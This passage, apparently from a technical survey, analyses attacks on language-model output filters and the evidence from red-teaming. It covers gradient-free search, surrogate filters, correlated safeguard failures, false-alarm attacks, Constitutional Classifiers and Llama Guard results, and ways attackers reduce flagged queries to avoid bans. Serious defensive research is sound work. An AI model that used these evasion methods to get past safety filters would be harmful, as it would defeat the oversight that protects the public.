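Generators usually pick each word at random from a list of likely ones, so the same request can produce a blocked output on one attempt and an acceptable one on the next. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that an evaluation therefore has to compare whole distributions of responses. This randomness gives the attacker another chance each time they resend a request, but it also makes candidates hard to compare. If one request gets past the filter 2% of the time and another 4%, the attacker would need about 1,100 attempts with each to tell them apart with a conventional statistical test (5% significance, 80% power). A swarm can tolerate some wrong comparisons and would need fewer attempts,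 but AdversarialPSO sends each candidate only once, so it would often record a lucky result as the swarm's best position and pull the other particles towards it.

The generator may also refuse. A refusal is harmless text, so it passes the filter, but it is useless to the attacker and h is 0. A search that rewarded only a low filter score could therefore settle on requests that the model always refuses.

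An answer that passes may still be wrong or too vague to use. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when someone gets around its refusals. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology, and then applied eight published ways of overcoming the refusals. The loss is

(accuracy before − accuracy afterwards) / accuracy before

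where "before" means before the model learned to refuse, and "afterwards" counts only the questions it answered. On mathematics the loss reached 92% for one method and was close to zero for others, even when the methods overcame refusals about equally often. A count of answers that weren't refusals would have rated them as equally successful.

Attackers may have trouble noticing the loss. A spammer knows what the message should say, but someone asking for dangerous technical help may lack the expertise to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. Nikolić and colleagues point out that even human evaluators need considerable expertise to do this. The attacker may therefore be unable to compute the fitness that the search is meant to raise.

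Finally, the attacker often learns only whether an output was blocked, so a search has no direction while every candidate is blocked. Image attacks that see only the label avoid this by starting from an image that is already misclassified. Against an output filter, the equivalent starting point would be a request that already produces a harmful, usable output that passes, which is what the attacker is trying to find.

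### An invented calculation

The following numbers are invented and describe no real system. Suppose that for a certain kind of request:

- the generator answers instead of refusing with probability 0.3
- the filter passes a harmful answer with probability 0.02
- an answer is usable with probability 0.2

If the three conditions are independent, the chance of success per attempt is 0.3 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.0012, so the attacker needs about 833 attempts on average. In 833 attempts, the model refuses 583 times and answers 250 times. The filter blocks 245 of the answers, and one of the five that pass is usable.

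The number of attempts needed varies widely around the average of 833. An attacker has only about a 63% chance of at least one success within 833 attempts, and needs about 2,500 attempts to raise that chance to 95%. Without the filter, the attacker would need 17 attempts on average. The filter misses one harmful answer in 50, so it makes the attack 50 times as long on average.

The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. The average of 0.0012 could instead come from 1% of requests that succeed 12% of the time and 99% that never do. An attacker who repeated one request would then usually fail every time, but one who found a good request could reuse it and would need only about eight attempts for each further success. The figure of 833 doesn't account for the possibility that a search might find such a request, which is why a search is useful to an attacker.

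### Why the conditions may not be independent

Multiplying the three rates is correct if each one is measured among the cases that met the earlier conditions. Multiplying rates that were measured separately assumes that they are independent.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that one input gets past two safeguards. It holds for any two yes-or-no events with probabilities p₁ and p₂:

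chance of both = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the events, which is zero if they are independent. In the invented example, an answer passes with probability 0.02 and is usable with probability 0.2. The square root is 0.056, so the chance of both is 0.004 + 0.056ρ. The next table multiplies this by the 0.3 chance that the model answers at all.

| Relation between passing and being usable | ρ | Chance per attempt | Average attempts |
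|---|---|---|---|
| No answer that passes is usable | −0.07 | 0 | never succeeds |
| Slightly negative | −0.05 | 0.00036 | 2,778 |
| Independent | 0 | 0.0012 | 833 |
| Slightly positive | 0.05 | 0.00204 | 490 |
| Every answer that passes is usable | 0.29 | 0.006 | 167 |

The three separate rates are the same in every row, so an operator can't tell from them whether an attack takes 167 attempts or never works. Even a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to detect in a small test, changes the number of attempts needed a lot.

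A negative correlation is plausible, since an answer may pass because it is too vague to be recognisably harmful. But this may matter less for stronger models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude models. On average, the small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it had the most time to reason. Losses were larger on questions that require reasoning than on those that mainly test knowledge. For one automated attack, they also found no sign that answers with lower classifier scores were less accurate. In the invented example, raising the share of usable answers from 0.2 to 0.9 would reduce the average number of attempts from 833 to 185.

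The generator's refusals and the filter's decisions are also likely to be positively correlated, especially when both are language models with similar training. If the generator fails to recognise a request as harmful, the filter may also misjudge the resulting output.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often safeguards miss the same actions when they check what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions they should have stopped. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of those actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. When one judge was paired with a set of fixed text-matching rules, only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors. Some other pairs of this kind overlapped even less than independence predicts.

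Yang's test did not include an attacker who adapted to the safeguards, and the judges checked actions rather than chatbot answers. An estimated 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on the method, arose because some cases are hard for any judge. The cause hardly matters to an operator, since the harmful action gets through either way.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an extreme example of how multiplying failure rates can mislead. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If they always failed in the same cases, all ten would fail together 10% of the time, as often as a single safeguard.

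### Three kinds of access

If the filter's weights are public, an attacker can download it, compute its gradients and test texts offline, where no one counts the queries. They don't need a surrogate because they have an exact copy. If they also run the generator themselves, they can leave the filter out. Public weights therefore matter most when a company uses a public filter with a closed model, a combination that François and colleagues include in their survey of safety tools.

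Even then, the filter's gradient only shows how the score would change with the output, and the attacker can change only the request. The closed generator provides no gradient, and its words are discrete choices. An attacker could use an open model as a surrogate for the generator, but the attack would then depend on the two models responding to requests in similar ways.

A moderation service accepts text from customers and returns a judgement. If it returns numerical confidences, the attacker is in the setting for which Mosli and colleagues built AdversarialPSO, but needs a version that searches over texts, like Zang and colleagues'. The attacker edits the classified text directly, with no generator adding randomness, and can see small improvements in the score. The attacker can also use the service as a surrogate for an AI company's deployed filter, most reliably if the company uses the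 same service with the same settings.

This access is most valuable to someone who already has the text and wants to publish it, like the spammers who attacked mail filters. It helps much less if the attacker wants the AI system to provide information they don't have, because they would need the answer before they could search for a version of it that passes. Rando and colleagues make a related point when they write that asking a model to repeat a harmful text reveals no meaningful new vulnerability.

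**The filter sits behind a generator and returns only a decision.** This setup combines all the difficulties for the attacker. If the reply is a short message declining the request, the attacker may not know whether the generator refused or the filter blocked an answer. A surrogate would help most here, but it is also hardest to build. Training one on the target's decisions requires pairs of texts and verdicts, and the system never shows the outputs it blocks. The attacker can instead use a public filter as a surrogate, but can't tell how closely it matches the target without sending queries. Those queries could get the attacker's account banned if the provider watches for flagged ones.

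### Two views of the threat

One view is that an output filter has the same weakness as every other trained classifier. According to Rando and colleagues, even the "toy" problem of resisting small changes to an image remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. A filter has a harder task, because the attacker may send any request and there is no formal definition of harm to enforce. The attacker needs the filter to miss only one harmful output, and may be able to reuse the request that produced it.

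A theoretical argument also supports this view. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show that for some language models no efficient filter on requests can work, because an attacker can easily construct harmful requests that the filter can't distinguish from harmless ones. They also describe a natural setting in which filtering outputs is computationally intractable. These results don't show that any deployed system is one of these cases. An operator may also be satisfied with a filter that makes misuse difficult, even if it can't stop every attack.

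The opposing view is that the extra conditions remove most of what a gradient-free search relies on. Such a search makes many small improvements, so it needs feedback that changes gradually, stays the same when a query is repeated, and measures what the attacker wants. A filter behind a generator may provide feedback with none of these properties. Results from automated attacks on language models give this view some support. Rando and colleagues describe searches over text as extremely inefficient and close to random search, and report that human experts still find better attacks than automated methods. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* adds that automated attacks usually have success rates well below 100%, even against undefended models.

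The second view is right that PSO's success rates can't be carried over to filtered AI systems, because the swarm attacks on images and text described earlier were guided by a classifier's scores and did not have to work through a generator. But the argument is a much weaker reason to trust the filters. If human experts are the best attackers, hindering a swarm leaves the main threat in place. Automated search has also improved. Zhu and colleagues report that a search using only queries evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers while the answers lost little accuracy. The extra conditions are best seen as obstacles that a skilled attacker can reduce and that shrink as models keep more of their abilities under attack.

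### Attacks that cause false alarms

An attacker may also want the filter to block harmless material, to make a competitor's service unreliable or lock out a particular user. This is easier than evasion in one respect, because the output doesn't have to be harmful or usable. The attacker only has to get the filter's score above the threshold, and a refusal by the generator would disrupt the service just as well.

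Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* on four guard models that screen images together with users' text. They slightly changed harmless photographs, as an attacker might before posting them online for other people to upload to an AI service. Because the attacker doesn't know what those people will ask, they tested each image with requests that hadn't been used to create it. When no pixel value could change by more than 16/255 (about 0.06), the guards wrongly flagged 76% to 86% of the image-and-request pairs.

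Shi and colleagues assumed full access to each guard's weights and used its gradients to change the images, so their attack was not gradient-free. When they tried images made for one guard on another, only 0.7% to 3.7% caused false alarms, which they attributed to differences in how the guards process images. A surrogate would therefore have been almost useless, at least among these four guards. Compressing or blurring the images reduced the attack's success rate but left it above 60%.

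The guards flagged almost none of the unchanged images, but this result doesn't measure how often they raise false alarms. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) points out that Shi and colleagues had kept only images that a guard considered safe and replaced any request that set off an alarm when paired with the unchanged image. In the same paper, one guard blocked 76% to 81% of harmless requests designed to be difficult, so some guards block many legitimate requests even when no one has tampered with an image.

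Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) had already studied this threat for text in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, although Shi and colleagues call it unexplored. They assumed that an attacker could insert a short string into another user's requests, for example through a compromised app. Against Llama Guard 3, a public safety classifier from Meta, an attack with gradients caused false alarms on 92% of harmless requests, averaged over three ways of placing the string. A search without gradients, which didn't need access to the weights, still reached 74%.

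The target mattered more. The gradient-free search made GPT-4o, a general-purpose model with its own safety training, refuse only about 13% of harmless requests. Strings made for Llama Guard 3 worked 66% of the time on its predecessor, Llama Guard 2, but only 28% on the original Llama Guard. They worked 55% of the time on Vicuna, an open chatbot model from outside the family, and 0.7% on GPT-4o. Sharing a family with the target was therefore a poor guide to how well a surrogate would work.

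Both studies attacked guards that screen what users send. To cause a false alarm in a pure output filter, the attacker would have to influence what the generator writes, and neither study tested that. False alarms can still help someone who wants harmful outputs to pass, because an operator who receives many complaints about blocked answers may raise the filter's threshold. Every harmful output that scores between the old threshold and the new one will then get through.

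## How output filters are built and how they have held up in tests

An early output filter from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, performed very well on ordinary text but poorly under attack. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had a language model add one sentence to a story and trained a classifier to block any sentence in which a character gets hurt. The filter blocked every sentence that the classifier scored above about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

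Researchers tested four versions of the classifier on 100,033 new samples, 2,447 of which described an injury. Each version missed two or three of these, or 0.002% to 0.003% of all samples. Someone checking samples at random would have to read at least 33,000 to expect one failure. Contractors using a tool to help them fool the first version found a failure every 13 minutes.

The first result measures average-case reliability, which is how often a filter is right about the inputs it normally receives. The second concerns worst-case reliability, which depends on whether any input fools the filter and how much work it takes to find one. A large random sample is good evidence of average-case reliability but nearly useless for judging the worst case, because an attacker doesn't pick inputs at random.

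The contractors' tool showed them the classifier's score, highlighted the most influential words and ranked replacements by how much each would lower the score. This is close to the greedy word search described earlier, with a person checking that the injury is still there. The highlighting used the gradient, so the attack was not purely gradient-free. The contractors could also write the continuation themselves instead of getting the story generator to produce it, so an attack on the whole system would probably take longer than 13 minutes.

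The thresholds may differ too. During training, the tool accepted any text that scored below 0.05, a much looser limit than the filter's 0.002. But a Redwood researcher later spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced an explicit description of a death that scored 0.001, which the filter would have let through.

One of Redwood's researchers had guessed that the tool made attacks about ten times as fast. When the team measured it, the tool made contractors only about one and a half times as fast; without it, they needed 20 minutes per failure. The researchers still suspected that the tool helped more with blatant failures, since most of the contractors' examples were borderline.

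Adversarial training on the contractors' examples roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it. The first and last versions of the filter each missed two injuries in the random samples, so that test showed no improvement. The researchers had hoped for a filter that never failed, and later said that their first announcement had been too positive.

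The low threshold also made the filter reject about a quarter of harmless samples. This hardly mattered for stories, because the generator could produce another sentence, and readers liked the filtered continuations about as much as the unfiltered ones. A chatbot can't solve the problem this way, because a student who asks how a particular reaction works needs an answer about that reaction.

### Written rules and synthetic examples

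Anthropic has published detailed tests of chatbot filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with one classifier for requests and another for outputs. The system's first version was meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The system is mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards for nearly all questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert would need a universal jailbreak because a complex scientific process has many steps. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a good answer for each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak is dangerous because the steps are no longer independent, since a method that works for one is likely to work for the rest.

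Sharma and colleagues start by writing a constitution, a plain-language list of what the filter should allow and what it should block. The list for chemical weapons allows explanations of school chemistry and blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers for each category. Further steps translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers train the classifiers on all these examples and on a large set of harmless requests. If a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for attackers to supply them.

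Chatbots usually show an answer while they are still writing it, so the output classifier can't wait for the end. After every token (a word or part of a word), it computes a score s that predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as the score crosses the threshold. Training therefore moves gradually towards using the highest score so far:

harm score after T tokens = max(s₁, s₂, …, s_T)

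If the first four scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.62 and 0.30, the harm score after each token is 0.05, 0.10, 0.62 and 0.62. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter stops the answer at the third token. Because the harm score has to stay below the threshold at every token, an attacker can't get an answer past the filter by adding innocent words at the end, the way spammers did with their messages.

### Tests of the first version

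In the first test, Sharma and colleagues invited people to attack the system, a practice called red-teaming, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. By that standard, none of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as those of the model without safeguards, no report contained more than five.

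This prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's public website, so its success is weak evidence about a filter that a company could use. The participants' successes were also partly artificial. Sharma and colleagues found that many had exploited the automatic grading, for example with very long answers that earned points by including a lot of material. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

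Sharma and colleagues then took a random tenth of the red-team prompts and measured how often they worked with different safeguards:

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| The model's own safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The output classifier stopped three quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier. This is some of the most direct evidence that an output filter adds protection of its own. The overall rates are low even without safeguards because many participants changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers, so the answers no longer contained the forbidden information.

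A later version with better training refused far fewer harmless requests. A company post with the same title, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a test on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, of which 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, but this increase was not statistically significant. They also increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues note that the extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, where harmless requests look most like harmful ones.

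The 4.4% figure is closer to an average over known attacks than to a worst case. Some of the prompts used techniques that did not appear in the training data, and some targeted classifiers specifically, but nobody revised them in response to what this system blocked. Sharma and colleagues also used their jailbreak dataset to choose the thresholds, so the result may be slightly better than it would be on new attacks.

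A public demonstration in February 2025 let attackers adapt. Over seven days, 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the system. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. It said the demonstration was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether their answers were detailed enough and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week.

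### Reading the request and the output together

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that separate classifiers were vulnerable to two kinds of attack. Some attacks scattered the harmful part of a request among harmless material. Others made the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the request. These attacks also made the model less accurate. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with another, losses of 56% and 34% by Nikolić and colleagues' formula. Cunningham and colleagues took this difference as a warning that attackers could probably find methods that reduced accuracy less.

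An exchange classifier replaced the input classifier. It first checks the request, then reads the answer alongside it as the model writes. An answer that is meaningless by itself is easier to judge next to the request that produced it. The system no longer needed a separate output classifier, but its safeguards took 50% more compute to run because a larger model now had to read every output.

A cascade reduced the compute needed for filtering. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because each alarm only triggers a check by the larger one. In the first cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If checking an exchange with the large classifier takes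 1 unit of compute, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units per exchange, and the small classifier accounts for about 77% of that.

In a cascade, an attack that the small classifier misses never reaches the large one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming, but they couldn't do the same for attacks that nobody had tried yet.

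In the final version, a linear probe replaces the small classifier. As a language model writes, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a score:

score = sigmoid(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations from all layers, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a public model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

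A probe that scores unfinished answers is difficult to train because the training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph but only one becomes harmful later, one copy of the paragraph is labelled harmful and the other harmless, and ordinary training would push the score for both towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position a weight proportional to exp(z), where z is the sum before the sigmoid, averaged over the last 16 tokens. If z is −3 in the opening paragraph and 2 in the harmful part, a position in the harmful part gets exp(5), or about 148, times as much weight. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. The averaging also prevents a single odd token from stopping an answer.

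When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines the probe's score with that of a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, weighting the two almost equally. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, these scores were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, and combining them stopped more attacks than either did alone.

The probe may also be harder for an outsider to imitate, because it reads a closed model's internal representations. A public filter reads text, so it would probably be a poor surrogate for the probe. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* claims that an attacker can trick the model's final output more easily than its internal representations. The human red-teaming can't confirm this, because the testers attacked the probe and the classifier together.

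### What the red-teaming can establish

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack all four designs to try to get answers to eight questions about dangerous weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to at least six of the eight with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Compute is given relative to the first system.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Compute | Traffic refused |
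|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. In a month of trials on real traffic, the probe escalated 5.5% of exchanges for a second look, and the full system flagged and refused 0.05%.

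Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, which is correct relative to the 0.38% from 2025. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the drop from that figure is about a third. The two intermediate designs had slightly lower refusal rates than the final one.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the first system's rate, testers would have found between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, but they found one. If the first and last systems were equally robust and vulnerabilities turned up at random among the queries, a gap at least this large in the last system's favour would still appear about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the rewards and four of the eight questions for the last two designs.

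The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none of their attacks got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The most damaging attack therefore got answers to six or seven. That result would help an attacker who lacks only a few steps of a long process much more than one who needs every step.

The result also doesn't show that no universal jailbreak exists. Testers who found such jailbreaks at a steady rate of one per 580 hours would still have a 5% chance of finding none in 1,736 hours. That calculation covers only attackers like the testers. Other attackers could succeed against the final system, as they did against the first cascade. The paid testers also failed to find an attack that got the first cascade to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial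 effort and automated tools.

The tests show that attacks have become harder for most people. Testers of the oldest design found four universal jailbreaks, after 27 hours each on average by their own estimates. The one high-risk vulnerability found in the newest design took 30 hours to find and wasn't universal. Redwood also measured its progress by the attacker's time, which is more informative than whether a filter is secure, because no filter has been so far.

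### Open filters

Many developers use a public filter instead of training their own. Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are among the best known, and *UniGuard* (2026) still uses both as baselines. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Llama Guard and several other filters on 417 harmful requests rewritten with published jailbreak methods. They ran each filter on both the request and the output, and an attack passed only if the filter missed it both times.

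The table shows Llama Guard's results when it protected Mistral-7B, an open model with weak safety training. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to improve its requests, while PAIR and TAP have a language model revise them. The last column shows the share of attacks that would have passed both checks if the filter's errors on requests and outputs had been independent. For AutoDAN, that is (1 − 0.67) × (1 − 0.81), or 6%.

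| Attack | Success without filter | Request flagged | Output flagged | Passed both | Passed both if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 98% | 67% | 81% | 13% | 6% |
| PAIR | 94% | 87% | 76% | 9% | 3% |
| TAP | 98% | 87% | 69% | 8% | 4% |

Llama Guard missed a third of AutoDAN's requests, but when it also checked the outputs, only 13% of the attacks got past both checks. But two to three times as many attacks passed as would have if the two checks had missed attacks independently. Using one classifier for both checks therefore gives less protection than the separate detection rates suggest.

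The output check did much worse when the model had stronger safety training. On Llama-2, PAIR succeeded 25% of the time, but Llama Guard flagged only 6% of the outputs. Even if every flagged output was harmful, the filter missed at least three quarters of the harmful ones. Some of the missed outputs may have been mild or vague answers of little use to an attacker.

Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack they tried could be detected by at least one filter, so earlier studies without filters probably overestimated the danger. That is fair, but an operator would have to run all the filters to get this coverage, and would then get all their false alarms too. The attacks were also designed to overcome a model's refusals, not to get past a filter, so an attacker who adapts to the filter should achieve higher pass rates than those reported.

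Results on published prompts can also overstate a filter's accuracy if it has seen similar prompts in training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared filters' accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public collections with their accuracy on 145 written for the study. The public prompts were openly harmful and easy to recognise, but judging the new ones required understanding their context.

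Qwen3Guard-8B had the best accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but reached only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian, a public filter from IBM, scored lower overall but dropped only 6.5 percentage points on the new prompts. An operator choosing between the two by their public results would have picked Qwen3Guard-8B, which did far worse on the new prompts.

The public collections also differ in what they count as harmful. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lists F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Switching Qwen3Guard-8B from its strict to its loose setting raised its score on one collection from 68.9 to 82.8 and lowered it on another from 91.4 to 76.0. *OpenGuardrails* ranks its own filter first, with an average of 87.1, but a lead of a few points is weak evidence of a better filter when a change of setting can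 move a score by 15 points.

### Attacks on deployed safeguards in 2026

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack using only blocked-or-not answers had succeeded against two leading deployed safeguards, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attack worked on requests, and UK AISI reports no separate test of an output filter. The finding shows that blocked-or-not answers can be enough to defeat a strong classifier, but not how much harder the attack becomes when the attacker can reach the classifier only through a model's outputs.

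UK AISI told both companies before it published, and both developed measures against the attack. The test accounts were exempt from bans, which matters when a provider monitors many queries together. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers had earlier found universal jailbreaks, which the company used to improve its filters.

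Anthropic designed its more recent filters to miss less harmful content, even if they raise more false alarms. For Claude Fable 5, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, it trained classifiers to distinguish four kinds of request, from clearly prohibited uses such as ransomware to harmless ones such as debugging. *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and that this "safety margin" is much larger than in earlier launches. It also acknowledges that the classifiers can miss dangerous content and that users can sometimes trick them.

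Users complained that the blocking was too broad. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* reports that the company later adjusted its biology classifier to flag far fewer harmless requests. When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to a less capable model, so users whose harmless requests are blocked get a weaker answer instead of no answer.

People disagree about how well these safeguards held. Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours on them without finding a universal jailbreak. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that attackers had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days. SecurityWeek reported one such public claim, which offered screenshots as evidence, and Anthropic's reply that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. Willison (2026)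 notes that Anthropic described the jailbreak that prompted a US government response as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

Both sides can be right, because a filter can stop every universal jailbreak that testers try and still let individual harmful answers through. Screenshots can't settle how useful those answers were. But even by Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, not finding a universal jailbreak doesn't show that the filter worked. Ratings depend on how much new capability an attacker gains, how many tasks the method works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily they can find it. Anthropic can also raise a rating because of one sufficiently dangerous output, even if the method that produced it is narrow or unreliable.

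## What repeated queries cost the attacker and reveal to the defender

The query counts in the earlier sections treat all queries alike, which is right for an attacker who pays a fixed fee for each one. But the operator of a filter may ignore thousands of harmless uploads and suspend an account over a handful of blocked ones. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore give flagged queries a separate cost:

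cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Q_total is the total number of queries, and c₀ is the base cost of each, such as a fee. Q_flagged is the number of flagged queries, which are those the classifier places in the class the attacker wants to avoid. Each flagged query adds an extra cost, c_flagged, which is much higher than c₀. Whether a query is flagged depends only on the classifier's output, so a puppy photo that a nudity filter blocks by mistake counts as flagged, while a nude photo that gets through does not.

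Debenedetti and colleagues counted both kinds of query for several attacks that use only the classifier's labels. The target was ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and they counted a query as flagged if the network still gave the picture its original label. The last column of the table adds a calculation of how many accounts the attacker would use up if the provider closed each one after ten flags.

| Attack | Distance limited | Median queries | Flagged | Accounts at 10 flags each |
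|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Euclidean | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) | 498 |
| Boundary Attack | Euclidean | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) | 385 |
| Sign-OPT | Euclidean | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) | 153 |
| HopSkipJump | Euclidean | 1,752 | 953 (54%) | 96 |
| HopSkipJump | largest change | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) | 179 |
| RayS | largest change | 328 | 244 (74%) | 25 |

RayS has by far the lowest counts, but only the second HopSkipJump row is a fair comparison, because the other rows use a different distance metric. If a flagged query costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, flagged queries account for 99.9% of RayS's total cost.

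A search that starts from the original input and follows the scores gets an even higher share of its queries flagged, because the classifier flags every candidate until one passes. In the two-feature example, the classifier flagged 14 of the swarm's 15 queries. AdversarialPSO averaged 1,224 queries per CIFAR-10 picture. Some of these were unflagged checks in its reduction step, but attacking one picture would probably still use up more than 100 accounts under the ten-flag rule.

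All these figures come from attacks on images and can't be used to predict results for text filters. When a filter checks a model's output, the number of flags depends on how often the model refuses and how often the filter catches what the model writes. The image tests have no equivalent of either rate.

### Trading flagged queries for unflagged ones

Debenedetti and colleagues also showed that an attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. This required two to three times as many unflagged queries for RayS, but could require 350 to 1,400 times as many for the attacks that limit the Euclidean distance.

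Whether the second trade is worthwhile depends on how much more a flagged query costs than an ordinary one. For HopSkipJump on ImageNet, the variant with the fewest flagged queries reduced them from 953 to about 610 but raised total queries from 1,752 to about 1.1 million. By the cost formula, this variant is cheaper than the original only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an ordinary one.

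Platforms don't publish how heavily they penalize flagged queries relative to unflagged ones, so Debenedetti and colleagues estimated this from moderation rules. Meta stops a user from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but lets the same user put 1,000 photos in one album. Twitter allows 2,400 posts a day. From this they guessed that an account can send 1,000 to 10,000 times as many unflagged queries as flagged ones. The break-even ratio of 3,300 lies inside that range, so it is unclear whether the trade would benefit an attacker on a real platform.

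The modified attack has a clearer advantage with RayS. On a commercial nudity detector, the ordinary attack took 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, and the modified one took 311, of which 79 were flagged. If each account is banned after seven flagged queries, the attacker needs 25 accounts for the ordinary attack and 12 for the modified one. The changes to the pictures were visible, but the content was still recognisable.

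### Comparing a user's queries

A search also produces queries that resemble one another, and few honest users send hundreds of nearly identical pictures. A swarm's queries are all altered copies of one input, and they become more alike as the particles converge. In the two-feature example, the average distance between two particles fell from 0.55 to 0.12 in four rounds.

In stateful detection, the defender records past queries and acts when new ones are too similar to them, which interrupts the series of small variations that the attacker's search depends on. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network to convert each picture into a list of 256 numbers, so that pictures that look alike get similar lists. For each new query, their detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages the distances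 to them. If the average is below a threshold, the provider closes the account.

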